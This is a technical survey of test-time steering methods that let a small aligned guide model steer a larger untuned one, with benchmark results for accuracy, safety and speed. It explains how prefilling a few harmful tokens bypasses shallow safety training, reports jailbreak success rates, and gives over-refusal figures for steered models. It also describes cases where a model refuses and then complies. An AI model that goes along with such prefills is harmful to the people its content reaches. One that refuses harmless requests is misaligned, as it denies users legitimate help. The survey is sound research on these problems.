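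In a separate test of BlendIn's settings, Qwen guiding Llama with the default settings scored 12% on the full GSM8K test and 30% on TruthfulQA, compared with 29% and 47% in the table above. The researchers used greedy decoding, so repeated runs should give almost the same scores. If the lower GSM8K figure is correct, BlendIn did no better than the untuned Llama alone. In the same test, raising the threshold to 0.5 gave the guide more opportunities to intervene, and the scores rose to 32% and 44%. The intervention paradox would predict the opposite for a bad guide, but the conflicting figures make the increase weak evidence against it.

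BlendIn's clearest advantage is speed. In a later test on 50 coding requests, it took 2.8 times as long as the target alone, while nudging, which called the guide about 31 times per answer, took 7.0 times as long. Fei and colleagues had measured a delay of only about 15% for nudging with caching, so a better implementation might remove much of the difference.

### Correct answers buried in extra text

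A month after publishing BlendIn, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) described a different way for guidance to fail. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, they used BlendIn to steer Mathstral 7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with four general-purpose guides of similar size. The last column shows how often the output contained the correct GSM8K answer but not as its final value, so it was marked wrong.

| Guide | Accuracy | Correct answer buried |
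|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1 | 16.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.8 | 16.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 76.5 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.7 | 61.3 |

No guide improved accuracy, and the Qwen guide cut it by 51 points. But adding the two columns shows that the correct answer appeared in 89.0% of outputs with that guide, almost as often as without one (90.5%). Mathstral reached the answer but kept writing, and the scoring program then extracted a different number. In one example, this happened after the model had worked out the correct answer of $18.

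Gan and colleagues attribute this to the guide overriding the target's decision to stop. That is hard to reconcile with BlendIn's gate, which should exclude the guide when the target is confident that the answer is finished. The text continued past an end marker in about 99% of outputs with each of the three guides from other families, but in only 24% with Ministral, which is from the same family as Mathstral. One possible reason is that the program sometimes failed to recognise the target's end marker. The Llama and Gemma guides did little damage despite the same 99% rate, so what the guide adds after the answer must also matter.

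Buried answers could also explain some of the Qwen guide's low GSM8K scores in the earlier study. Extra text after the answer would lower accuracy, and it would also raise the intervention rate if the target model had low confidence in its next tokens. The correlation between intervention rate and accuracy could then arise without any confusion in the reasoning. Gan and colleagues expect the problem to be rare when both models are general-purpose, but they report no measurements for such pairs.

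BlendIn also did not improve safety in the follow-up. On specialised models for code, mathematics and medicine, it scored the same as the target alone, while nudging scored slightly higher on each. For the mathematics model, 92% of responses were safe with BlendIn and 95% with nudging. The developers' newer method steers the target's internal activity instead of its tokens.

### When a developer should use nudging

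Meta and Google have released aligned versions of the two target models in the table of six pairs, and these are a better option than nudging. They scored 87% and 86% on GSM8K, about 20 points more than the best nudged pair. Each is the same size as its untuned counterpart and needs no second model.

Running the guide alone takes less compute than nudging. On GSM8K, two of the guides scored 45% and 53% alone, while the four pairs without Qwen scored higher, at 58% to 67%. But on TruthfulQA, only one of the six nudged pairs beat its own guide, and by a single point. On such questions, adding the large target model helped almost not at all and sometimes reduced the guide's accuracy.

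Nudging therefore makes most sense for a target that has no aligned version, such as a new base model or one trained for a special purpose. Developers still have to test each pair, because they can't reliably predict the result from the model family or the guide's own accuracy. Gan, Li and Luo suggest trying different settings on 100 examples, at about five minutes per setting. With that sample size, the margin of error is up to 10 points, so developers can detect a pair as poor as Qwen and Llama but can't reliably choose between two similar thresholds. Before that test, they can measure the intervention rate on requests with no marked answers to identify pairs that need closer checking.

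## Other rules for deciding when the guide should act

The confidence gates in nudging and BlendIn depend only on the target model's top probability, not on whether the guide is likely to do better at that point. Cascade researchers have worked on this problem for longer. A cascade runs a small model first and passes the input to a larger one if the first model's confidence is low. In nudging, the second model is the smaller one, but the same theory applies.

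### The best rule, and why no program can apply it

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the best possible rule for two models that each choose one answer. Written for a target and a guide, it hands over an input $x$ when

$$\Pr(\text{guide is right} \mid x) - \Pr(\text{target is right} \mid x) > c$$

Here $c$ is the penalty for using the second model, expressed as a loss of accuracy. The rule depends on a difference between two models, but a confidence gate measures only one of them. The gate makes the wrong choice in both of the invented cases below, where $c$ is 0.05 and the target's confidence matches its real accuracy.

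| Chance that target is right | Chance that guide is right | Best choice | Gate with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.25 | Keep the target | Hands over |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | Hand over | Keeps the target |

A confidence gate can match the best rule if the target's weakest inputs are also those where the guide has the largest advantage. This happens, for example, when the second model is equally reliable on every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations where the gate can fail:

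- The second model is a specialist that does well on only some inputs.
- Some of the labels are random, so neither model can predict them and handing over gains nothing.
- The inputs differ from the training data, which makes the first model's confidence unreliable.

A small aligned guide seems to be useful mainly for style and refusals. When a large base model is unsure of a date, the small guide is probably less reliable than the base model.

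Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding*, extended the rule to single tokens. With $p$ for the target's predictions and $g$ for the guide's, the best rule hands over when

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim P}\left[\ell(v, p)\right] > \mathbb{E}_{v \sim P}\left[\ell(v, g)\right] + c$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how badly a model predicted the token $v$, and $P$ is the true distribution of the next token. No program can compute these averages during generation, because $P$ is unknown. For an open-ended request, $P$ would have to describe how a good answer continues, which both models only estimate.

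The rule also treats each position separately, with the earlier text fixed, so it doesn't account for how one word can change the rest of an answer.

A practical substitute is to compare the two models' own confidence and hand over when

$$\max_v p(v) < \max_v g(v) - c$$

This works only as well as the models are calibrated, meaning that tokens given a probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. Aligned models tend to be much more certain than base models, as Shi, Yang and colleagues found with Llama 2, so a direct comparison may favour the guide even where it is no more accurate.

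Another option is to learn the rule in advance. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small additional model on labelled examples to predict which of the two models would do better. They found that such rules could improve considerably on a confidence gate in all three difficult situations.

Judging individual tokens rather than whole distributions also helps. Narasimhan and colleagues paired a small and a large version of Google's T5 model to translate English into German, and compared rules that took no longer than the large model alone. A threshold on the small model's confidence scored 17.8 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations), and comparing the two models' confidence scored 18.0. A rule that rejected a token if the large model gave it a much lower probability than its own top choice scored 22.5. The models sampled their tokens at random, so even a confident model sometimes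 drew a bad one, and only the last rule could catch it.

### KAD: replacing only the unlikely tokens

Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro (2025), in *KAD*, apply token-level decisions to steering. Nudging either keeps the target's whole distribution or discards it. KAD, short for knapsack approximation deferral, decides separately for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\pi(v) = p(v)(1 - d_v) + g(v) \sum_w p(w)\, d_w$$

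A token keeps the probability that the target gave it if $d_v = 0$ and loses it to a pool if $d_v = 1$. The program then divides the pool according to the guide's preferences, so a token that lost its probability can regain some if the guide favors it.

To choose which tokens to reject, Hammal and colleagues minimise the expected loss on the tokens the target keeps, subject to a budget $b$:

$$\min_d \sum_v P(v)\,\ell(p, v)(1 - d_v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_v P(v)\, d_v \le b$$

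Without the budget, the best solution would be to reject every token and use only the guide. The budget makes this a knapsack problem, in which the aim is to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. A token's weight is its probability, and its value is the expected loss avoided by rejecting it. An exact solution is impractical for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, and $P$ is unknown here too, so the method uses two approximations.

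The first approximation replaces the budget with a fixed penalty for each unit of probability rejected. With the usual logarithmic loss, it rejects every token with $p(v) < \lambda$. The second keeps the budget, uses the target's own probabilities in place of $P$, and rejects the least likely tokens until rejecting another would exceed the budget. Nudging is also a special case of the first approximation, with a loss that depends only on the target's top probability.

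The earlier three-token example shows the difference. Both rules below use a threshold of 0.4.

| | "Answer" | "Sure" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Guide | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Nudging | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| KAD | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Nudging does not change the target's predictions because the probability of "Answer" is above the threshold. KAD keeps "Answer" but rejects the other two tokens, and the guide reassigns most of their probability to "Sure".

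Hammal and colleagues tested KAD with a 1B guide for OLMo 2 13B and a 1.7B guide for Qwen3 14B. The OLMo 2 results below use a threshold of 0.4 for both nudging and KAD.

| Test | Target alone | Guide alone | Proxy-tuning | Nudging | KAD | Target's aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.5 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 61.9 | 72.3 | 84.3 |
| MATH500 | 9.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 39.6 |
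| SVAMP | 57.6 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 75.3 | 87.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 29.6 | 43.8 | 63.3 | 57.8 | 61.9 | 82.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 19.4 | 48.4 | 55.8 | 46.3 | 55.6 | 76.9 |

KAD beat nudging and the guide alone on all five tests, while nudging scored below its own guide on three of them. The original experiments included a sixth test, TruthfulQA, but the same researchers dropped it from their next study because the correct option in their copy of the dataset was always A. A model that favoured the first option would have scored well.

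Part of KAD's lead may come from the way tokens were sampled. Fei, Razeghi and Singh designed nudging with greedy decoding, but here every method sampled at a temperature of 0.7. When the target is confident, nudging samples from the target's full distribution and occasionally draws a very unlikely token. KAD never draws such a token from the target. In a test on MATH500 with a threshold of 0.4, it kept exactly one of the target's tokens at 88.6% of positions and none at 9.5%, so it mostly used either the target's most likely token or a token from the guide. Testing nudging with greedy decoding, or with unlikely tokens cut off, would show how much of the improvement comes from the guide.

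KAD also suits speculative decoding, the drafting technique that speeds up contrastive decoding and proxy-tuning. Hammal and colleagues measured higher acceptance rates for KAD than for nudging with drafts of three, five and seven tokens, which made generation faster.

### One scheme for nudging, KAD and proxy-tuning

In a second study, Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro (2026), in *On the Rejection Criterion for Proxy-based Test-time Alignment*, describe these methods as versions of one procedure:

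1. The target draws a draft token $v$ from its distribution $p$.
2. The program rejects the draft with some probability $\mu_v$.
3. If it rejects the draft, the guide draws a replacement from its own distribution $g$.

The methods differ only in $\mu_v$. For nudging, $\mu_v$ is 1 for every token if $\max_w p(w) < \lambda$, and 0 otherwise. For KAD, it is 1 if $p(v) < \lambda$.

Proxy-tuning looks quite different, since it multiplies the target's probabilities by a ratio. But if $s$ is the distribution that proxy-tuning produces, the same procedure can often reproduce it with

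$$\mu_v = \frac{p(v) + \alpha\, g(v) - s(v)}{p(v)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the overall share of drafts that the program rejects. In the three-token example, proxy-tuning gave "Answer", "Sure" and "The" probabilities of 0.08, 0.79 and 0.13. The procedure gives the same probabilities if it rejects "Answer" 92% of the time and "The" 72% of the time, and always keeps "Sure".

It isn't always possible, because every $\mu_v$ has to lie between 0 and 1. This requires a single value of $\alpha$ that satisfies

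$$\alpha\, g(v) \le s(v) \le p(v) + \alpha\, g(v)$$

for every token. The earlier example of Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace fails this test. Proxy-tuning raised the correct city from 0.30 to 0.72. The small tuned model gave each of the two cities 0.48, so it would have to replace at least 87.5% of the drafts to supply the missing 0.42. Those replacements would also give the wrong city at least 0.42, but proxy-tuning gives it only 0.24. No rejection rule can therefore reproduce proxy-tuning here.

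### A rule that also uses the guide's confidence

Hammal and colleagues argue that a low top probability is a poor sign of uncertainty because several continuations may be equally good. A model that is about to give an example might assign a probability of 0.35 each to "like" and "such" (as in "such as"). Both are correct, but a gate that hands over to the guide whenever the top probability is below 0.4 would do so here.

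Their alternative is the "conservative confidence bet", which rejects the target's draft token if

$$p(v) < \max_w g(w) - \lambda$$

This rule compares the draft's probability with that of the guide's best guess instead of a fixed threshold, and the margin $\lambda$ favours the target. If the guide is equally undecided between "like" and "such", the target's word stays. If the target gives its draft 0.80 and the guide gives its favourite 0.95, the guide takes over with a margin of 0.1, whereas under nudging or KAD it would not at their usual thresholds. The formula has the same form as one of the token-level rules that Narasimhan and colleagues proposed for cascades.

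The table shows average accuracy on the five tests, for thresholds of 0.4 and a margin of 0.2.

| | OLMo 2 13B, 1B guide | Qwen3 14B, 1.7B guide |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 34.1 | 74.1 |
| Guide alone | 48.2 | 73.3 |
| Nudging | 50.2 | 78.7 |
| Proxy-tuning | 53.7 | 79.4 |
| KAD | 57.7 | 80.3 |
| Confidence bet | 58.9 | 80.5 |
| Target's aligned version | 74.1 | 82.3 |

The confidence bet and KAD perform too similarly to rank. The bet beat KAD most clearly on MATH500 with OLMo 2, scoring 26.4 against 23.4, or 15 more correct answers out of 500. KAD did slightly better on both commonsense tests with Qwen3.

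The margin matters most when the guide is no better than the target. Without it, the bet scored 74.7 on CommonsenseQA with Qwen3, while the target alone scored 76.9. This would be expected if the aligned guide's confidence overstates its accuracy, since the rule would then switch to the guide too often. With OLMo 2, where the guide was much better than the target, removing the margin lowered scores by only 3 points on average.

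The bet also needs the guide's prediction at every token, so it loses the main computational advantage of a hand-over. Nudging and KAD use only the target's probabilities to determine when the guide should act.

In these experiments, proxy-tuning did better than nudging with both pairs, the reverse of Fei and colleagues' own comparison. The conditions differed in several ways, including that Hammal and colleagues used sampling and describe nudging as passing one token at a time, whereas the original method passes whole words. Which method does better therefore seems to depend on such details, and neither result settles which is more accurate.

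### Acting only when the supervisor is confident

TUSA, a method from Zhu and colleagues, decides when to act from the steering model's confidence rather than the target's uncertainty. The steering model is the 4-million-parameter accept-or-reject agent that was close to chance at most positions. It reads the target's internal state, but it is not a language model and can't suggest a word. When it rejects a token, the program tries the target's next most likely one.

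TUSA consults the agent's verdict only when this score is high enough:

$$R = (\ln 2 - H) \cdot S$$

$H$ is the entropy of the agent's verdict. It is highest, at $\ln 2$, when the agent is split evenly between the two options. A 55–45 split makes the first factor 0.005, and a 95–5 split makes it 0.49. $S$ measures how rare the token is in a large collection of text, from 0 to 1, so "the" scores low and "trafficking" scores high. The threshold is a multiple of the average score over the last ten tokens, so it adapts to the text.

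The targets were instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The gate opened at 27% to 67% of tokens, depending on the model and test, and at about half on average. TUSA still took about as long as always-on guidance by the same agent, because the agent is tiny and the target does nearly all the computing.

Zhu and colleagues used two judge models to score each pair of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each figure below is the percentage of answers on which TUSA did better than always-on guidance minus the percentage on which it did worse, averaged over three sets of safety prompts.

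| Target | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | +27.2 | −8.1 | +9.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | +18.1 | −7.2 | +5.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | +7.4 | −5.8 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.5 | +9.1 | +5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.8 | +1.7 | +2.9 |

TUSA did better overall in 14 of the 15 separate comparisons, but it was less harmless in eight of the nine that used a Mistral model. An answer counts as an overall win only if it is better on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and as a loss only if it is worse on both. Ties aside, this makes the overall score the average of the other two, so a gain in helpfulness can hide a drop in harmlessness. The headline claim of a gain in "safety preference" of up to 15.6% comes from a test with Mistral v0.1, where helpfulness rose by 36.2 points and harmlessness fell by 5.5.

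The loss may occur because the gate favors rare words. Refusals often depend on very common ones, such as "I" and "cannot", and the gate tends to disregard the agent's output for those. But removing the word-rarity factor did not help overall. In one comparison, the gain over always-on guidance was at most 4.5 points without the factor and 4.5 to 11 points with it.

TUSA beat a gate that opened equally often, but at random, by 6 to 12 points on average on the three safety sets, so the choice of tokens clearly matters. However, Zhu and colleagues tuned the threshold for each model and each test on separate validation data. A deployed system could not do this because it would receive a mixture of requests.

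### Steering by expected reward at uncertain points

Hu and colleagues take the opposite approach to TUSA and let the target's uncertainty decide. They call their method sparse junction steering, a junction being a point where the answer could plausibly go several ways. At these points, a value model estimates how good the finished answer will be if each candidate token comes next. The program then adjusts the target's probabilities:

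$$\pi(v) \propto p(v)\, e^{\beta V(v)}$$

$V(v)$ is the estimated value and $\beta$ sets the strength. The program scores only the target's most likely candidates. Everywhere else, the target generates text as usual.

The value model is difficult to train because the available scores apply to complete answers, not to single tokens. Earlier methods trained it to predict the final score at every point in the answer, and it learned to give almost the same value everywhere. Hu and colleagues instead require only the average of its predictions to match the final score, which lets the values vary between tokens. With steering at every token, this change raised the safety score of Qwen3 1.7B, as measured by a separate reward model, from 13.0 to 16.3. The untuned model alone scored −6.5.

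They compared several ways to choose the junctions:

- opening the gate at random
- steering only the first tokens of the answer
- looking for high entropy, or for a sudden rise in it
- looking for points where the target's attention reaches far back in the text

Intervening when entropy was high worked best at almost every intervention rate. Steering the first tokens was competitive on safety prompts at low intervention rates, but it soon stopped improving as the rate rose, and it did worse on general requests. The best entropy threshold was usually about 1, roughly the uncertainty of a choice between three equally likely tokens.

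This seems to conflict with Hammal's argument that uncertainty is a poor signal, but intervening unnecessarily should do less harm with a value model than with nudging. If "like" and "such" are equally good, the value model should give them similar scores and leave the target's choice almost unchanged. Nudging would give the choice to a weaker model, whose next word could be worse.

Steering 20% to 40% of tokens was enough for the untuned Qwen3 models to match or exceed the official instruction-tuned versions on most tests. Steering about 20% of tokens also usually matched generating eight complete answers and keeping the best, with about a quarter of the computation. But other settings required steering up to 80% of tokens. Untuned Llama 3 models matched their official versions on safety, but not on helpfulness or honesty.

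The target model's predictions were less certain for harmful prompts than for ordinary ones, so the same threshold triggered more steering on the harmful prompts. A single threshold therefore worked for several purposes, whereas in TUSA the best settings differed between tests.

In the main experiments, the value model was as large as the target, so those results provide little evidence about small guides. In a separate test, value models of 3 and 4 billion parameters successfully steered targets of 8 and 14 billion, often with fewer interventions. The reward model that scored the answers comes from the same series as the one used in training, though it is built on a different base model, so the two could share preferences that people do not have. Hu and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge and found the same trends.

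### Learning when to act

All of these gates use a formula chosen by hand. In *TARo*, Rai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train a router to make the decision. They first train a reward model on worked mathematical solutions to judge individual steps. The router then sets how much the reward model influences each token. This resembles Jitkrittum's proposal to use examples to learn when the second model will help, since no one can calculate this at inference time.

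Rai and colleagues report that, in the best cases, their method improved reasoning performance by 22.4% over the target alone and by 8.4% over earlier token-level methods. It also improved clinical reasoning and instruction-following, although the reward model was trained on mathematics. The router worked on larger targets without further training. Having to retrain it for every target would remove much of the advantage of leaving the target frozen.

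### The case against confidence gates

*STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and Kuznetsov, 2025) argues against using confidence at all to decide where to check a model's output. One of its two reasons is that a model can be confident and wrong, and a rule that checks only when the model is unsure will miss these errors.

The second reason is that servers generate many answers at once, and graphics processors are most efficient when every answer advances in step. With a confidence gate, each answer needs help at a different moment. Suppose a server writes 32 answers together and each has an independent 10% chance of a hand-over at any given token. At least one answer will then need the guide at about 97% of steps, and the others may have to wait. The time saved by skipping tokens in one answer can therefore disappear on a busy server. Most speed tests of these methods time one answer at a time or don't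 report the batch size, so this problem may not show up in their results.

STARS instead checks the text at fixed intervals, whatever the model's confidence, so all the answers can pause together. On a standard set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, Quamar and colleagues report quality "competitive" with the best uncertainty-based methods and better use of the hardware. This supports the argument about efficiency more strongly than the claim that confident errors do much damage on this test. If they did, catching them should have given STARS a clear lead in quality.

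Hu and colleagues partly concede the first objection, acknowledging that some low-entropy tokens can have large effects later in the answer. Their finding that random gates perform poorly does not answer the objection, because a random gate leaves most tokens unchecked, while a check at the end of each interval covers everything written since the last check. The confidence bet partly addresses the problem, since a sufficiently confident guide can overrule a confident target. It fails if the guide is confident and wrong, whether or not the target is confident in the same mistake.

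## Making an unsafe model refuse: safety gains and needless refusals

Refusal should be among the easiest behaviours for a small guide model to add to a larger one, because it depends more on wording than on knowledge. Proxy-tuning and nudging both made untuned models much safer in tests, but those tests could not show whether the steered models also refused requests they should have answered.

### Why the opening words matter

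Aligned models tend to begin their refusals in the same few ways. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B Chat 330 harmful instructions, and it began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then started untuned models' answers with similar openings and let the models continue. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

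| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B, untuned | Gemma 7B, untuned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

In ordinary text, people who say they cannot do something rarely go on to do it, so a model trained only to predict text usually continues a refusal that has already begun.

Safety training seems to rely on the same shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared aligned and untuned models on a set of harmful answers and found that their predictions differed most at the first few tokens. The training data contains few refusals that come after a harmful beginning, so the model gets little training in refusing partway through an answer. When the researchers started an aligned model's answer with a few harmful tokens, the share of harmful answers rose from almost zero to more than 50%.

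Different safety training can make its effect last further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged method that suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training at token positions 20 to 100. But a guide that acts only at the start of an answer can't give the target model this resistance to unsafe tokens at later positions.

### SafeDecoding: a safer model for two tokens

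*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a safer model for only the first two tokens, and the target writes the rest alone. The safer model is a copy of the target, trained with LoRA to refuse 36 harmful requests, so it is as large as the target, unlike the small guides used in most of this field.

The program considers only tokens that rank highly in both models, and gives each one the score

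$$p(v) + \alpha\,(g(v) - p(v))$$

Here $p$ is the target's probability, $g$ is the safer model's, and $\alpha$ is 3. At $\alpha = 1$ the score is the safer model's probability, so setting $\alpha$ to 3 exaggerates the difference between the two models. Suppose the target gives "Sure" a probability of 0.80 and "I", the start of "I cannot", a probability of 0.05. The safer model gives them 0.10 and 0.75. The scores are then −1.30 for "Sure" and 2.15 for "I", so the answer begins with "I".

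Xu and colleagues steer only the first two tokens because steering the whole answer could make the model too cautious and would take longer. On Vicuna 7B, a chat model with weak safety training, six kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) succeeded 40% to 100% of the time. SafeDecoding cut these rates to between 0% and 9%. It added about 7% to the generation time, and the model's score on MT-Bench, a 10-point test of general helpfulness, fell only from 6.70 to 6.63.

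The model refused and then complied in 31 of 250 responses (12%), though Xu and colleagues call such cases rare. Their measure of attack success counts any response with a standard refusal phrase as safe, so it would miss these failures. GPT-4's harm ratings are more reassuring, averaging at most 1.44 out of 5 for each of the six attacks on Vicuna. The helpfulness tests used general requests, so they provide little evidence of how the model treats harmless requests that sound dangerous.

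### AlignBeam: translating the guide's tokens

SafeDecoding requires both models to have the same vocabulary. AlignBeam (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) removes this requirement. It is meant mainly for specialised models that became less safe after further training on medicine, finance or mathematics. The guide in the main experiments is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an aligned model with 3 billion parameters.

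To mix the two models' predictions for one token, the program follows these steps:

1. The guide reads the request and the answer so far, and the program takes its 50 most likely next tokens.
2. The program converts each of these tokens to text, then splits the text with the target's tokeniser.
3. If the result is a single target token, the program gives it a score that combines both models' probabilities.
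4. If the result is several tokens, the program drops it. This happens to about 12% of the guide's tokens when the models come from different families.

The score is the same weighted mix of probabilities as in BlendIn, but the guide's weight $\alpha$ is fixed, usually at 0.5. The guide has more control than its weight alone gives it, because even at $\alpha = 0$, a token outside the guide's top 50 can't be chosen, however high its probability under the target.

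The program produces an answer in three phases. First, it starts three separate answers, one from each of the three highest-scoring tokens. Second, it adds five more tokens to each answer, always choosing the token with the highest mixed score. Third, the target finishes all three answers alone. The same Qwen model that acts as the guide then judges each answer for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, and the program returns the one with the lowest rating.

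Another rule lets the target add only a short continuation when an answer begins with a standard refusal, because untuned models tend to invent material after a refusal.

### Results on five targets

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused before and after steering. Most AdvBench and HarmBench prompts ask for harmful content directly, while WildJailbreak prompts hide the request in a longer story or scenario.

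| Target | AdvBench | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 17.5 → 94.4 | 15.0 → 79.6 | 13.3 → 19.7 |
| MedLlama 3 8B (medicine) | 40.2 → 91.7 | 16.8 → 78.4 | 14.1 → 16.2 |
| Finance-Llama3 8B | 29.6 → 94.8 | 23.4 → 79.6 | 42.7 → 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B Instruct | 11.2 → 80.6 | 12.6 → 63.5 | 11.5 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, untuned | 91.9 → 95.8 | 61.7 → 80.8 | 16.1 → 20.9 |
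| Average | 38.1 → 91.5 | 25.9 → 76.4 | 19.5 → 21.0 |

The gains on direct requests are large for every target except Qwen3, which already refused most of AdvBench. The method also raised refusals on AdvBench from 16.4% to 87.3% for an untuned Llama 3.1 70B.

Most of the effect came from a few tokens. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with a higher weight of 0.85, mixing three tokens raised AdvBench refusals to 92.7%, and mixing 20 raised them only to 97.3%. This strongly supports Qi's account of early tokens.

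On WildJailbreak, refusals rose by only 1.5 points on average. Chawla and colleagues say this is because the prompts spread the harm over a long text, while the guide influences only the first six tokens of the answer. The guide may also fail to recognise the attacks. When the 3B guide steered Meta's aligned and better-defended Llama 3.1 8B, the share of WildJailbreak answers judged safe fell from 62.2% to 52.0%. Testing the guide alone on the same prompts would help to separate these explanations.

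The mathematics model needed the guide for 20 tokens instead of six. With six, it began with a refusal but then gave the harmful answer. The longer guidance reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

To test how much the guide's alignment mattered, Chawla and colleagues replaced the guide with its untuned version. Llama 3.1 8B still refused 69.4% of AdvBench requests, which they attribute to the search over several answers. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because searching without mixing any further tokens gave only 30.4% in the earlier test. Untuned Qwen models may refuse often, as Qwen3 8B did. The aligned guide added 25 points, so the guide's training does matter. Steering can also transfer harmful behaviour, as Fei and colleagues acknowledge for nudging.

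### The problem with counting refusal phrases

The refusal rates above come from a program that looks for 22 phrases, such as "I cannot" and "I apologize". The list also includes single words like "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful", which can appear in an ordinary answer. The program counts a response that apologises and then gives dangerous instructions as a refusal, and it misses any refusal that uses none of the listed phrases.

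The number of refusals counted can depend heavily on the guide's style. When Chawla and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the guide for the untuned Llama, the program that checks for refusals found them in only 7.1% of AdvBench answers, fewer than without a guide. But a judge model rated 99.6% of the same answers safe.

Judge models have the opposite weakness with untuned targets. Untuned targets sometimes produce incoherent text, which a judge correctly rates as harmless although it isn't a refusal. By the judges' ratings, steering reduced the share of harmful answers from 33.5% to 2.8% on AdvBench and from 45.8% to 10.8% on HarmBench. These gains of 31 and 35 points are much smaller than the 53 and 50 points from counting phrases, but they are better evidence of how often the system produces something dangerous.

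Steering did not make the finance model safer on WildJailbreak. Its refusal rate, measured by counting listed phrases, fell by 9.5 points. The phrase count exaggerated the drop, but the share of answers the judge rated safe also fell, from 43.2% to 41.4% in the full results. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the guide merely replaced cautious phrases on the list with polite refusals that are not on it. They also say the judge's ratings confirm that the answers became safer, which their full results contradict.

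### Needless refusals, accuracy and speed

The steered models also refused more requests, including harmless ones. The table shows how often the program found a refusal phrase in the untuned Llama 3.1 8B's answers.

| Test | Alone | With AlignBeam |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 5.6 | 40.0 |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful) | 11.0 | 22.3 |
| JailbreakBench, harmless requests | 10.0 | 26.0 |

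Chawla and colleagues report the XSTest figures as over-refusal, but 200 of the test's 450 prompts are harmful. A refusal rate of 40% is 180 prompts, and in principle all of them could be harmful ones that the model was right to refuse. The other two tests contain only harmless requests, so their results are clearer evidence that needless refusals at least doubled.

These needless refusals are hard to remove by adjusting the method. Steering the first three tokens, which produced most of the safety gain, also raised refusals on XSTest from 5.6% to 40.7%. Changing the weight $\alpha$ had little effect on needless refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, because they come from the guide.

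A smaller guide made needless refusals worse. With untuned Qwen2.5 7B as the target, the refusal rate on XSTest was 40.0% with an aligned 7B guide and 78.9% with a 0.5B one. Even if the target refused all 200 harmful prompts with the smaller guide, it must also have refused about 155 of the 250 harmless ones, unless the phrase count misidentified some refusals. The smaller guide also led to fewer refusals on HarmBench, so it was worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

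Filtering requests with LlamaGuard, a model trained to detect unsafe text, blocked more harmful requests than AlignBeam did. It caught 99.4% of AdvBench and 98.2% of HarmBench, but also blocked 34.5% of OR-Bench-Hard. Chawla and colleagues present AlignBeam as a better balance, but the choice between the two methods depends on whether a missed attack or a needless refusal is worse.

They also tried starting every answer with "I cannot comply with that request because". The program reported refusals in only 23.7% of OR-Bench-Hard answers, although every answer began with one, apparently because it did not count the supplied opening. This makes the fixed opening look far more selective than it is. A guide is useful because it can supply a different opening for a harmless request.

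Accuracy fell by 0.4 points in two tests, from 77.0% to 76.6% for the mathematics model on GSM8K and from 13.1% to 12.7% for the medical model on MedQA, a medical exam. But the researchers ran these tests with different settings from the safety tests, using one answer instead of three, no judge, and a more permissive prompt for the guide, so the results don't show how much the safety settings reduce accuracy. The medical model also scored so low to begin with that the test could hardly detect a drop in accuracy.

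With the standard settings, steering made Llama 3.1 8B take 5.1 times as long per answer and the mathematics model 6.6 times as long. Most of this time is spent finishing three answers, though the user sees only one. A version that produces one answer takes about twice as long as the target model alone and keeps about 80% of the safety gain.

### Comparison with proxy-tuning and contrastive decoding

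Qwen3 8B has the same vocabulary as the guide, so Chawla and colleagues could also steer it with proxy-tuning and a form of contrastive decoding that considers only the top tokens. They describe both as subtracting an "unsafe direction" at each token. Their contrastive decoding therefore differs from the original, whose weak model carries no information about when to refuse.

The first column of figures shows the untuned model's score according to each benchmark's judge, and the others show the change in percentage points.

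| Test | Target alone | AlignBeam | Proxy-tuning | Top-k contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 95.6 | +3.8 | +2.5 | +2.7 |
| HarmBench, standard | 80.8 | +9.0 | +2.4 | +5.4 |
| HarmBench, contextual | 64.5 | +25.8 | +4.9 | +11.3 |
| JailbreakBench, harmful | 81.0 | +10.0 | +11.0 | +9.0 |
| Sorry-Bench | 55.2 | +24.5 | +13.0 | +14.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 27.6 | +5.0 | +1.8 | +3.5 |
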